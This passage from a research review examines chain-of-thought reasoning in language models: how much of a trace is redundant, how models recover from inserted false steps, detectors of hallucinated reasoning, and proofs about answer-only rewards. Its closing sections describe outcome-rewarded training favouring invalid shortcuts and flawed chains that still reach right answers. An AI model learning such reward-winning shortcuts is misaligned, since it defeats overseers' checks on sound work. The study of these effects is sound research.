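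Zhai and colleagues used 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem from each of four models. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 reached the right answer, and the redundancy figures cover only those. They also gave the same partial traces to an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it for the answer.

| Model | Problems | Average steps | Median k* | Redundancy (same model) | Redundancy (outside model) |
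|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

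Redundancy was between 61% and 93% when the model read its own trace, and between 31% and 60% when GPT-4o-mini read it. In six of the eight rows, the model could answer after a single step in at least half of the traces.

MATH-500 problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. All four models had lower redundancy at level 5 than at level 1, but their level 5 redundancy was still 46% for R1-Distill-7B, 59% for DeepSeek-R1, 83% for Qwen3 and 85% for QwQ. Qwen3 needed an average of 1.0 steps at level 1 and 30.5 at level 5.

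A robustness check in the same paper puts DeepSeek-R1's redundancy on MATH-500 at about 76%, rather than 69%. The paper states that the two figures agree to within 0.3 points, but they differ by about 7, so the exact percentages need some caution.

The ratio also depends on the length of the trace. If only the first step is needed, a five-step trace is 80% redundant and a 50-step trace is 98% redundant. R1-Distill-7B's relatively low score on GSM8K is partly due to its short traces, because the highest possible score with 5 or 6 steps is about 80%.

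Min and colleagues made a related estimate for five models on tests that included AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. They found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. This range may be lower because their tests were harder on average.

### When the question is enough

If a model can answer from the question alone, every step looks redundant. Forcing an answer with no reasoning (k = 0) would test for this, but Zhai and colleagues start at k = 1 and report no such baseline. This is a serious gap because the most common result in their table is that one step is enough, and the first step often restates the problem.

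Two of the paper's examples both score about 99%, but only the second trace clearly had the answer written down after step 1. The first problem asks for the number of ways to seat people around a circular table when certain people can't sit together. DeepSeek-R1's trace has 141 steps, and k* is 1. According to the paper, step 1 only sets up the counting method. If so, the answer wasn't in step 1, and the model must have done the remaining calculation internally or recalled the result. The second problem is about the domain of log x². Step 1 already establishes that x can't be zero, which settles the answer, and the next 85 steps repeat the same reasoning.

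In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models needed their reasoning to answer correctly. They had five models answer each problem without reasoning, sampled five answers from each, and counted the reasoning as necessary if at least four were wrong. On MATH-500, each model completed between 370 and 479 problems, and the reasoning was unnecessary for 17–28% of them.

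These are mostly different models from those in the truncation study, but the figures give a sense of scale. Suppose R1-Distill-7B could have answered a quarter of its MATH-500 problems without reasoning. Those traces would each score about 97%, and the rest would have to average about 49% to give the reported 61.3%. That is still a lot of redundancy, but less than the reported average. The effect could be larger for QwQ and Qwen3, whose median k* is 1 on both sets of problems.

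Using the outside model reduces this problem somewhat, since GPT-4o-mini is weaker at math than most of these models. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the gap for Qwen3 is large (57 to 60 points) because Qwen3 processes text in its own style well. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 can work out more of the answer on its own. Testing both models with only the question would help distinguish these explanations.

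GPT-4o-mini could also solve some problems by itself. It was instructed to use only the reasoning supplied, but it saw the problem and had to answer. The outside model in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) could reply "N/A" if a partial trace wasn't enough, so it had less reason to solve the question itself.

### Lucky hits and hindsight

The first correct answer may also be a lucky guess. A model might answer correctly after step 4, wrongly after step 5 and consistently correctly only from step 15, but k* would still be 4. Longer traces allow more lucky guesses because the model answers again after every step. If each forced answer in a 50-step trace had an independent 10% chance of being right, k* would average about 10 and redundancy would be about 80%, even if the steps were useless. Forced answers at neighbouring steps are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. A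 stricter definition would require the answer to stay correct at every later step.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of stability in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They found that models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer well before the trace ended, often in a single step. Stopping near that point shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. This result supports the idea that long traces contain a lot of unnecessary text, and it doesn't depend on when a correct answer first appears, which could be a matter of luck.

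Even when k* isn't luck, finding it requires the right answer, which a model in use doesn't have. Min and colleagues tested a rule that stops the model as soon as consecutive trial answers agree. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, the rule removed 88% of the tokens, close to the 91% that Zhai and colleagues call redundant for the same model and benchmark, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.0%. Averaged over all five tests, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%, so agreement between two early answers was poor evidence that the model had finished.

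More careful rules, applied while the model is reasoning, saved much less than the 91% that looks unnecessary in hindsight. Min and colleagues' own method stops the reasoning once the steps become repetitive and the trial answers are both stable and confident. It removed 29% of Qwen3's tokens on MATH-500 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2%. A simpler rule based on confidence alone removed 35%.

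Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often repeats an intermediate result before its final calculation.

### Deleting steps

Zhai and colleagues also deleted one step at a time, kept the rest of the trace and asked for the answer again. They call a step critical if deleting it makes the answer wrong. On MATH-500, 80 of 8,507 steps (0.9%) were critical, and on GSM8K, 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) were. Qwen3 had the highest rate of any model, 8.9% on GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1 had no critical steps on GSM8K.

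This test is in one respect more lenient than truncation, although they describe it as stricter, because the later steps stay in place. If someone deletes "3 × 12 = 36" from the pens trace, the next lines still contain 36 and the last line still contains 40. In a separate test, Zhai and colleagues showed a judge only the last 5% of each of QwQ's traces, and the judge gave the right answer every time. If a model can copy the answer from the end of a trace, deleting a step from the middle will rarely stop it from answering correctly.

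Deleting one step at a time also can't show how many steps could be removed together. If a trace calculates 36 twice, either calculation can be removed, but perhaps not both. So even if more than 90% of steps can be removed individually, it may not be possible to remove 90% of the trace at once.

Deleting many steps together is therefore more informative. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) removed steps in which the model was least uncertain about what to write next. R1-Distill-7B kept its full accuracy of 74% at a cutting rate of 80%. At 90%, accuracy fell to 68%, or to 70% if a placeholder marked each gap.

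Nikankin and colleagues used the most careful version of this test. They kept only problems that the model needed to reason through, and removed any step that stated the answer or was enough to produce it. They then found the shortest opening section of the reasoning that still led to the right answer in at least four of five attempts, and removed steps from it for as long as the model kept succeeding. The remaining text also had to be plausible as the model's own writing, to rule out tricks such as inserting the answer.

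The remaining core made up 18–31% of the opening section, depending on the model and the problem set. So even where reasoning was necessary, the model did not need most of its steps. This result is better evidence of redundancy than the truncation ratios, although the procedure still used the correct answer to decide which deletions to keep.

The models probably did not depend on a single core set of steps. Removing steps in random order left 22–33%, only slightly more. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and ranked the steps by importance, removing steps according to its ranking left 31–43%, which was worse than random order. This is a reason to doubt measures that rely on a reader to pick out the important steps, since the model may not need a step that matters in a written proof.

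### Steps that check or explain

A step may be worth writing even if the answer doesn't need it. The cutting studies mostly examine traces that ended correctly, so they count a check that found no error as redundant, as the earlier definitions do.

Li, Shi and colleagues studied what happens when models keep working after giving an answer. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 often corrected a wrong answer, but they also often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro rarely did either. The value of continuing therefore depends on the model, and a rule that always stops at the first answer would prevent both the corrections and the new errors.

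Other steps help the reader. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a problem about which of five runners had the highest average speed. After the first step, the model already gave its final answer a probability of 97%. It then wrote ten more steps, working out the speeds correctly, and named Evelyn. By the truncation definition those ten steps are probably redundant, but without them a reader would have no reason to believe the answer. (Whether such steps play any causal part in the model's own reasoning is a separate question.)

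### Inserting false and irrelevant steps

If checks matter mainly when something goes wrong, one way to test them is to introduce errors deliberately. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026). They took correct traces from nine open models and cut each one at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each cut they altered the trace in one of seven ways and let the model continue from there eight times. The traces came from 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had originally solved.

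A model counted as recovered on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered nearly every time, whatever the change. Larger models recovered more often, and changes near the start of a trace did more damage. In one comparison with cuts at the 30% point, QwQ-32B recovered on 99.3% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model on 94.0% and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 65.3%. The strongest models still recovered on more than 99% of problems after five false steps, with some of their own reasoning between one step and the next.

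One example problem involved putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number. The researchers inserted a made-up rule that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to what the problem said.

These recovery rates probably overstate how well models deal with their own mistakes. Even the smallest model could solve the problems, and the false steps may have stood out because a different model wrote them. Models sometimes wrote "Wait" even after a correct step from another model. A model can also recover more easily from a late insertion if the trace has already stated the answer, which the measures of external redundancy suggest is common.

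Recovery made the traces longer, by an amount that depended on what the researchers inserted. The table shows the change in length relative to the original trace, excluding the inserted text. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has its own column because it behaved so differently.

| Change to the trace | Other eight models | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 0% to +14% | +404% |
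| False step | +9% to +32% | +390% |
| False mathematical fact | +11% to +66% | +392% |
| Start of reasoning on another topic | +21% to +146% | +441% |
| Random characters | +6% to +111% | +502% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +53% to +665% | +625% |

Irrelevant text lengthened most models' traces more than a false step did. Some of the increase comes from the interruption itself. QwQ's traces grew by 16% after a false step and by 8% after a correct one, so only about half of the increase is due to the error. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so its figures are almost useless for measuring how much errors lengthen a trace.

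The experiments also suggest that some apparently redundant text helps with recovery. In ordinary traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after the inserted text improved recovery by 20.5 percentage points when the model had been led onto another topic near the start, but by only about 1 point after a false step.

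The seventh change paraphrased the correct trace up to the cut while keeping its meaning. This removed many of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. The traces became 22–62% shorter for seven of the nine models. But paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting false steps. Paraphrasing changes more than doubt, so this doesn't prove that the missing checks caused the drop.

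## Signals in the model's probabilities and hidden states

The judges and reward models described so far work from the written trace, where a fluent false step can read like a true one. ReasonEval, for example, recognised only 21% of the wrong steps in PRMBench. Apparent care in the text isn't much of a guide to correctness either. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model about internet protocols. Phrases such as "but wait" appeared about 13 times per trace when it answered correctly and 28 times in one group of hallucinated traces, where reflection often strengthened a false claim. Judging every step with a large model also takes a lot of compute when a trace has hundreds of steps.

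Some researchers look at numbers a model computes while it writes. These include the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens and its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces for each token.

### Information gained at each step

Ton and colleagues start from the idea that a sound step should make the right answer easier to predict. They cut traces after each step, attach the right answer (whether or not the trace reached it), and train a second model, the supervisor, to predict that answer from the partial trace. The information gain of a step is then:

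gain = log(probability of the right answer after the step) − log(probability before the step)

Here is the short pens trace with invented probabilities. Before any reasoning, the supervisor gives 40 a probability of 0.20.

| Step | Probability of 40 afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Check: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 36 + 4 = 40 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

A gain near zero is a warning sign, but it doesn't identify the fault. If the second step were the made-up law about dozens, the supervisor might still assign 40 a probability of 0.80, and the false step would score zero, like the redundant one. As in the truncation tests, every step would also look unnecessary if the supervisor could solve the problem from the question alone.

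Ton and colleagues tested the method on the arithmetic task mentioned earlier, in which Llama-3-8B works out 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The model got these steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and their average gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. The lowest gain correctly identifies the step with the most errors. But the second step had a smaller gain than the first despite being right more often, so the size of a gain doesn't measure how reliable a step is. Even a correct third step would also give little information to a supervisor that can add.

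In another experiment, information gain distinguished incorrect from correct steps better than a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. GPT-4 rewrote solutions to grade-school problems so that every multiplication was wrong. The researchers then selected traces so that subtraction, though done correctly, also appeared only in traces with wrong final answers. The outcome-trained reward model gave both operations low scores, while information gain was 0.026 for multiplication and 1.06 for subtraction.

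That result fits the method's purpose better than its theory. According to the theory, once a model fails at a step the answer depends on, no later step should add information. Yet in all three of the paper's example traces, subtraction comes after a wrong multiplication. In one, the solver gets a room's seating capacity wrong and then correctly works out that 24 chairs are occupied, which still helps find the answer.

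On the human-labelled steps in PRM800K, the average gain was 0.168 for correct and useful steps, 0.058 for wrong steps and −0.011 for neutral steps, so neutral steps scored slightly lower than wrong ones. Ton and colleagues left out the neutral steps when they tested detection. With equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, the method flagged 84% of the wrong steps and 37% of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 74%, compared with 69% for the outcome-trained model. The supervisor was GPT-2, a small, old model that can't solve competition mathematics, so many gains may only reflect the answer, or part of it, appearing in the text.

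A false step can also have a clearly positive gain. In one of the arithmetic traces, Llama calculates 3 × 51,290 as 153,770 instead of 153,870. The result is wrong by only 100, so it still contains most of the digits a supervisor needs to predict the final sum. This is a problem for Ton and colleagues' claim that an incorrect intermediate step should have zero gain even when the final answer is right.

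They had few such cases to test it on. Only 1.2% of their arithmetic samples combined a wrong intermediate step with a right final answer, which is roughly 3% of the samples with right answers (about 42% of the total). The task has only three steps, so errors have little chance to cancel, and the figure is weak evidence about longer problems.

Calculating the gain requires the correct answer, so researchers can use the method to study a model or filter training data, but not to check a model's answer when the correct one is unknown.

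### Change in the late layers

Sun and colleagues calculate their score from the reasoning model's own hidden states, without needing the right answer. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to estimate roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

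The Reasoning Score of a step is calculated as follows:

1. For each token in the step, take the hidden states at several later layers. For R1-Distill-7B, the researchers chose these from layers 14 to 26.
2. Use the logit lens to turn each hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary.
3. Measure how far these probabilities are from the final layer's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.
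4. Average the result over the chosen layers, then over the tokens in the step.

Suppose the model has written "36 + 4 =" and is choosing between "40" and "36". If the probability of "40" rises from 0.90 at a late layer to 0.95 at the final layer, the divergence is about 0.005. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.90, the divergence is about 0.37. Sun and colleagues interpret a large divergence as deep reasoning and a small one as shallow pattern-matching.

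To test this interpretation, they took 300 grade-school problems and had GPT-4o add a clause to each that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. R1-Distill-7B solved the problems, and GPT-4o marked the steps where the clause had misled R1-Distill-7B, excluding steps that mentioned the clause only to dismiss it. The marked steps had significantly lower Reasoning Scores than the others. The researchers used only traces with correct answers, so this is one of the few results in this area that apply directly to flawed steps in traces that reach the right answer.

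They then compared hallucinated and truthful traces on mathematics, science and multi-passage questions, and describe three patterns:

- **Unstable early scores.** Hallucinated traces had more variable scores in their first half, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give 0, while scores of 1, 3, 1 and 3 give 0.5.
- **Attention to suspect steps.** In the last quarter of a hallucinated trace, the model paid more attention to earlier steps with unusually low or very high scores.
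- **High scores with high uncertainty.** Steps with higher scores usually had lower perplexity, meaning that the model found its own words more predictable. In steps with extreme scores, which Sun and colleagues call "overthinking", perplexity was higher than in stable steps.

Their detector, RHD, is a weighted sum of the average Reasoning Score and a measure of each pattern. The table shows the AUCs of RHD and some alternatives for separating hallucinated from truthful traces by R1-Distill-7B. An AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated trace a higher score than a random truthful one, so guessing gets 0.5.

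| Detector | Mathematics | Science | Multi-passage questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHD | 0.798 | 0.653 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.751 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore (also uses hidden states) | 0.754 | 0.649 | 0.670 |
| Perplexity | 0.703 | 0.543 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.556 | 0.569 | 0.542 |
| Length of the trace | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.582 |

RHD did best in two of the three subjects. For the larger R1-Distill-14B, its AUCs were between 0.73 and 0.76. These are useful results for a method that doesn't need a second large model, but the dataset is small. For mathematics, this test used one hallucinated and one truthful trace for each of 57 questions. An AUC of 0.80 therefore has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, which is larger than the 0.05 lead over GPT-4o.

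### Whether the score measures depth

The detector's success doesn't show that the Reasoning Score measures depth of reasoning. The conference version of the paper, *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), still describes the score as separating "shallow pattern-matching from genuine deep reasoning", but there are several reasons to doubt this.

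A late layer might change its prediction because the model is making an inference or because it is choosing between two synonyms. And a model that can easily add 36 and 4 may predict 40 well before the late layers, which would give a sound step a low score. The experiment with irrelevant clauses has a similar problem. A misled step probably repeats words or numbers from the added clause, and copied text is easy to predict, so the low scores could reflect copying. In that case, a correct step that restates the question would score low too. Comparing misled steps with correct steps that copy just as much text would help to test this explanation.

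The detector makes little use of average depth. Sun and colleagues chose the four weights separately for each subject and model. For classifying single traces, the best weight for the average Reasoning Score was zero in five of six cases. The exception was R1-Distill-14B on multi-passage questions, where the weight was 1.0. Because the weights can't be negative, greater average "depth" counted as evidence of hallucination in that case. The variation in the scores and the attention to steps with unusual scores helped more often.

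The scores are also puzzlingly small. The paper multiplies them by 100,000 and counts anything above 4 as overthinking. That threshold is an average divergence of 0.00004, out of a maximum of about 0.69. If the scale is right, even a step with "excessive" reasoning hardly changes the model's prediction in its late layers. "Late-layer change" would be a safer name for what the score measures. Sun and colleagues also use the score as a training reward in a method called GRPO-R. The interpretation matters more there because the model learns to produce whatever the score measures.

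### Bad steps and traces that have gone wrong

RHD gives one score to a finished trace. In January 2026, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, described a detector that runs while the model is still writing. It keeps two scores, one for whether the current step is bad and one for whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong as a whole. A version of the pens trace shows the difference:

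| Step | Is this step bad? | Has the trace gone wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 35 | Yes | Yes |
| 35 + 4 = 39 | No | Yes |
| Wait, 3 × 12 is 36 | No | No |
| 36 + 4 = 40 | No | No |

Gan and colleagues draw a similar distinction with their break and repair probabilities, but their reward model takes the text as input. Lu and colleagues train probes, small classifiers that take the reasoning model's hidden states as input. For each sentence, they average the hidden states of its tokens, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first because later tokens carry information about the whole sentence. Averaging over the entire trace worked less well because each new step changes the average less as the trace grows.

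The second probe also receives the first probe's score. During training, it pays a penalty if it stays calm when the step score is high:

penalty = (step score − trace score)² × (step score)², or zero if the trace score is higher

The penalty is about 0.40 when the step score is 0.9 and the trace score is 0.2. It is only 0.008 when the step score is 0.3 and the trace score is zero, so low scores have little effect. The trace score can stay high after a step that looks correct, as it should after "35 + 4 = 39".

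Lu and colleagues used about 200,000 steps from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided the labels. In this table, each "baseline" is the accuracy of always giving the more common label, assuming the test traces had the same mix of labels as the full dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Step AUC | Step accuracy | Step baseline | Final AUC | Final accuracy | Final baseline |
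|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8 | 80.4 | 61.2 | 72.7 | 78.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.7 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 81.1 | 76.1 | 66.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 92.7 | 86.3 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 51.7 |

The paper reports "over 87% accuracy" at both levels, but only the DeepSeek model reached that. For the other two, the claim fits the AUCs better than the accuracies. Llama's final accuracy of 78.0% is only slightly better than calling every trace hallucinated, since 73.5% of its answers were wrong. The DeepSeek result is much stronger, at 36 points above the baseline.

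A streaming detector misses the largest share of bad steps early in a trace, when it would be most useful because there is still time to stop or redirect the model. On Llama's traces, the step probes found only about a third of the bad steps in the first third of the reasoning, compared with over 80% in the last third. Example traces also show the second score rising quickly after an error and falling slowly after a correction, so the detector can keep signalling an error for several steps after the model has fixed it.

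Both this detector and RHD need hidden states, which companies don't normally provide for their commercial models. The probes also need labelled steps from each model they monitor.

### Comparing several traces

If hidden states aren't available, another option is to ask the model the same question several times. Older detectors of this kind check whether the final answers agree. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also compares the reasoning.

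In one of their examples, a small reasoning model had to name the city where the company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of its four answers were New York, but it was guessing the company each time. One trace said that the company was Smith Barney, another connected it with the advertising firm Ogilvy, and another settled on "Smith & Nance".

The detector, RACE, generates five extra responses. A model with 8 billion parameters then reduces each trace to the steps that lead to its answer, and RACE adds four scores:

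- how far the main trace's key steps contradict the other traces, with more weight on steps that matter to the answer
- how much the final answers vary in meaning
- how poorly the main trace's key steps predict the other answers
- the share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the shortened version

On HotpotQA, RACE had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.81 across seven reasoning models, 1 to 4 points higher than the best method that compared only answers. The improvement depended on shortening the traces. When Wang and colleagues used only contradictions between the full traces, the AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.66, probably because long traces contain many ideas that the model considers and drops.

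The fourth score is relevant to redundancy because it measures how much of the trace concerns things that turned out not to matter. Traces full of abandoned ideas were barely more likely than direct ones to end in a wrong answer, and the score by itself had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57 on five models.

RACE took about 49% longer than generating a single response. Roughly four-fifths of the extra time went on generating the additional responses in parallel, and most of the rest on shortening the traces. RACE works with models available only through a commercial interface. Its main weakness is that it can miss mistakes the model makes consistently. If all six traces cited the law about dozens, the step would look reliable.

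### When the answer is right

A detector could complement outcome rewards by finding flawed traces with right answers, which those rewards miss. The main tests of RHD, the streaming detector and RACE can't show whether these methods find such traces, because of how the researchers chose their labels.

Sun and colleagues define reasoning hallucination as requiring a wrong conclusion, so they call a trace hallucinated only if, from some step onwards, more than 90% of 16 fresh continuations reach a wrong answer. A trace with a false step but a reliably right answer can therefore only be labelled truthful, and flagging it would count as an error by the detector.

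In one other experiment, they used RHD to rank R1-Distill-14B's correct traces. They trained a small model on the best-ranked 20% and compared it with a model trained on a random 20%. The model trained on the ranked traces scored higher on MATH-500 (52.0% against 50.4%) but lower on one set of graduate-level science questions (21.0% against 23.0%). This is weak evidence that RHD can separate better correct traces from worse ones, and nobody checked the steps in the selected traces.

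For the streaming detector, Lu and colleagues kept only traces where the final label for the whole trace matched the correctness of the answer, so a trace with a right answer had to end in a sound state. They also removed traces that were in a wrong state for about five steps or more and then supposedly recovered at a step that was itself wrong. This would exclude some traces in which a muddled argument suddenly reaches the right answer. The final score is therefore best understood as a prediction of whether the answer is right.

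The step labels are more promising, because a step can be labelled bad even if the trace ends correctly. But the main results combine traces with right and wrong answers, and Claude knew whether the answer was right when it labelled the steps. Yeadon and colleagues found that such information can strongly influence a judge. In a manual check of 5% of the data, experts agreed with more than 96% of Claude's labels. This supports the labels overall, but it doesn't show how reliable they are for traces that end correctly.

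Wang and colleagues label a response by comparing its final answer with the official one. If the right answer to the Robert Smith question had been New York, a trace that invented a company there would have counted as truthful. RACE might still have given it a high score because the other traces named different companies, but the test would have counted that score as a false alarm.

Of the four tests, Ton and colleagues' comes closest to testing step correctness because it uses the human labels in PRM800K, but they don't report results for right answers separately on that dataset either.

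Even a detector that worked equally well on both kinds of trace would be harder to use on traces with right answers, because false steps are rarer there. In the 2025 study of internet protocols by Lu and colleagues, 0.68% of claims were hallucinated in traces with right answers, compared with 12.8% and 18.1% in two groups of hallucinated traces. If a detector flagged 84% of false claims and 37% of true ones, as information gain did with steps in PRM800K, about one flag in four would be correct in the group with 12.8% false claims, compared with about one in 65 in the traces with right answers.

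## Proofs and training runs on rewarding only the final answer

Outcome rewards give the flawed pens trace the same credit as a sound one, so training makes both more likely. But flawed traces usually end in wrong answers more often than sound ones do, and training makes wrong answers less likely. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger over a full training run. Some have proved that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning on average, while others argue that they increase hallucination.

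### Outcome and process feedback in 2022

Uesato and colleagues made an early comparison on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured trace error, the share of right answers whose trace had at least one step that human raters judged wrong.

One version of the model learned only from outcomes. It started with five worked examples in its prompt, generated 96 traces for each problem, and trained on the ones that reached the right answer, repeating this for five rounds. This method, called expert iteration, is a form of reinforcement learning, but unlike GRPO it doesn't penalise failures. Another version learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues count this as process feedback because the model learns from the full working. A third version did the imitation training and then the outcome training.

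| Training | Wrong final answers | Trace error | Range of trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Imitation, then outcome | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |

The low end of each range counts an error only if both raters found one, and the high end counts one if either did. Because the raters disagreed so much, the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

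In one example, the outcome-only model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

These results show that imitating human solutions led to lower trace error than outcome training did. They don't show that outcome training made the traces worse, because no trace-error figure is reported for the model before training. The only before-and-after comparison is between the last two rows, where trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

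Even a real rise of that size could be harmless. The model solved about 2% more of the problems after outcome training, and the newly solved problems were probably harder than average. If all the new answers had flawed traces, trace error would rise by two to three percentage points even if the model solved the rest exactly as before.

Uesato and colleagues also found that outcome labels can provide a useful signal about steps. Their reward model, trained only on outcome labels, agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with outcome labels only 77% of the time. When this reward model chose among the imitation model's 96 samples, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. A reward model trained on human step labels did only slightly better, at 3.5%.

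The outcome-only version also improved when it trained on the reward model's scores instead of on right answers. The version's trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the reward model selecting the final sample in both cases. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier for a reward model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside simple mathematics, because simple mathematics problems are rarely answered correctly with wrong steps.

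### A proof that sound chains gain on average

Wen and colleagues proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning under certain conditions. Their argument uses three quantities for a given question:

- p is the share of the model's chains that are sound.
- α is the chance that a sound chain reaches the right answer.
- β is the chance that a flawed chain reaches the right answer.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). A sound chain has an average reward of α, so its average advantage is (α − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives:

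average advantage of sound chains = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

average advantage of flawed chains = −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound chains more likely on average.

Suppose 30% of chains are sound, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2. The mean reward is then 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

| Chain | Answer | Share of all traces | Advantage |
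|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 27% | +1.20 |
| Sound | Wrong | 3% | −0.83 |
| Flawed | Right | 14% | +1.20 |
| Flawed | Wrong | 56% | −0.83 |

The average advantage is about +1.00 for sound chains and −0.43 for flawed ones. But a flawed chain that reaches the right answer still gets +1.20, and about a third of the rewarded traces (14 of 41) are of this kind. Because GRPO here rewards only the final answer, sound chains have the higher average only because four out of five flawed chains reach a wrong answer.

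The theorem also assumes that groups are large and contain both right and wrong answers. Its most important assumption is that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues justify this by noting that models learn a good deal of logic in pretraining, but they accept that the assumption can fail when a model has picked up a false pattern that happens to give right answers.

The same algebra applies to any two kinds of chain. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. If long chains reach right answers more often than short ones, GRPO makes long chains more likely. This can leave a model writing more than it needs to on easy questions.

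### Shortcuts that pay better than sound reasoning

Some kinds of flawed chain can become more common even when the average advantage of flawed chains is negative. In the example above, suppose that 10% of traces use an invalid shortcut that reaches the right answer 95% of the time, and that the other flawed chains, 60% of traces, succeed 7.5% of the time. β is still 0.2 and the theorem still holds. But the shortcut's average advantage is +1.10, compared with +1.00 for sound chains, so training favours the shortcut most.

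Whether this happens in practice depends on the training questions. A shortcut that works on 95% of them is hard to remove with outcome rewards alone. Adding questions on which the shortcut fails would lower its success rate and therefore its advantage.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, apply similar reasoning to single steps. They model a chain as a series of choices among fixed operations, with a checker that sees only the final output. For each possible choice at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

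ratio = chance of success if the model makes this choice / chance of success if it doesn't

Training makes the choice more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. When the correct choices have a clear enough advantage, training finds the whole correct sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, training can settle on a wrong sequence.

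In the pens problem, a correct step can have a ratio below 1. Suppose a weak model writes either 3 × 12 = 36 or 3 × 12 = 35. After writing 36, it adds the 4 loose pens correctly half the time. After writing 35, it miscounts the loose pens as 5 in 60% of cases, and the two errors cancel. The ratio for writing 36 is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, so outcome rewards push the model towards writing 35.

If the model were better at the last step, so that 36 led to 40 in 90% of cases, the ratio would be 1.5 and the model would learn the correct multiplication from the same reward. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the outcome of training can depend on the starting model in this way even for very simple problems. Their setting is much simpler than real training, since the model can only choose among operations it already has and learns only from its successes. But their proof explains why the same reward could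 improve one model's steps and make another's worse.

### Counting only sound solutions

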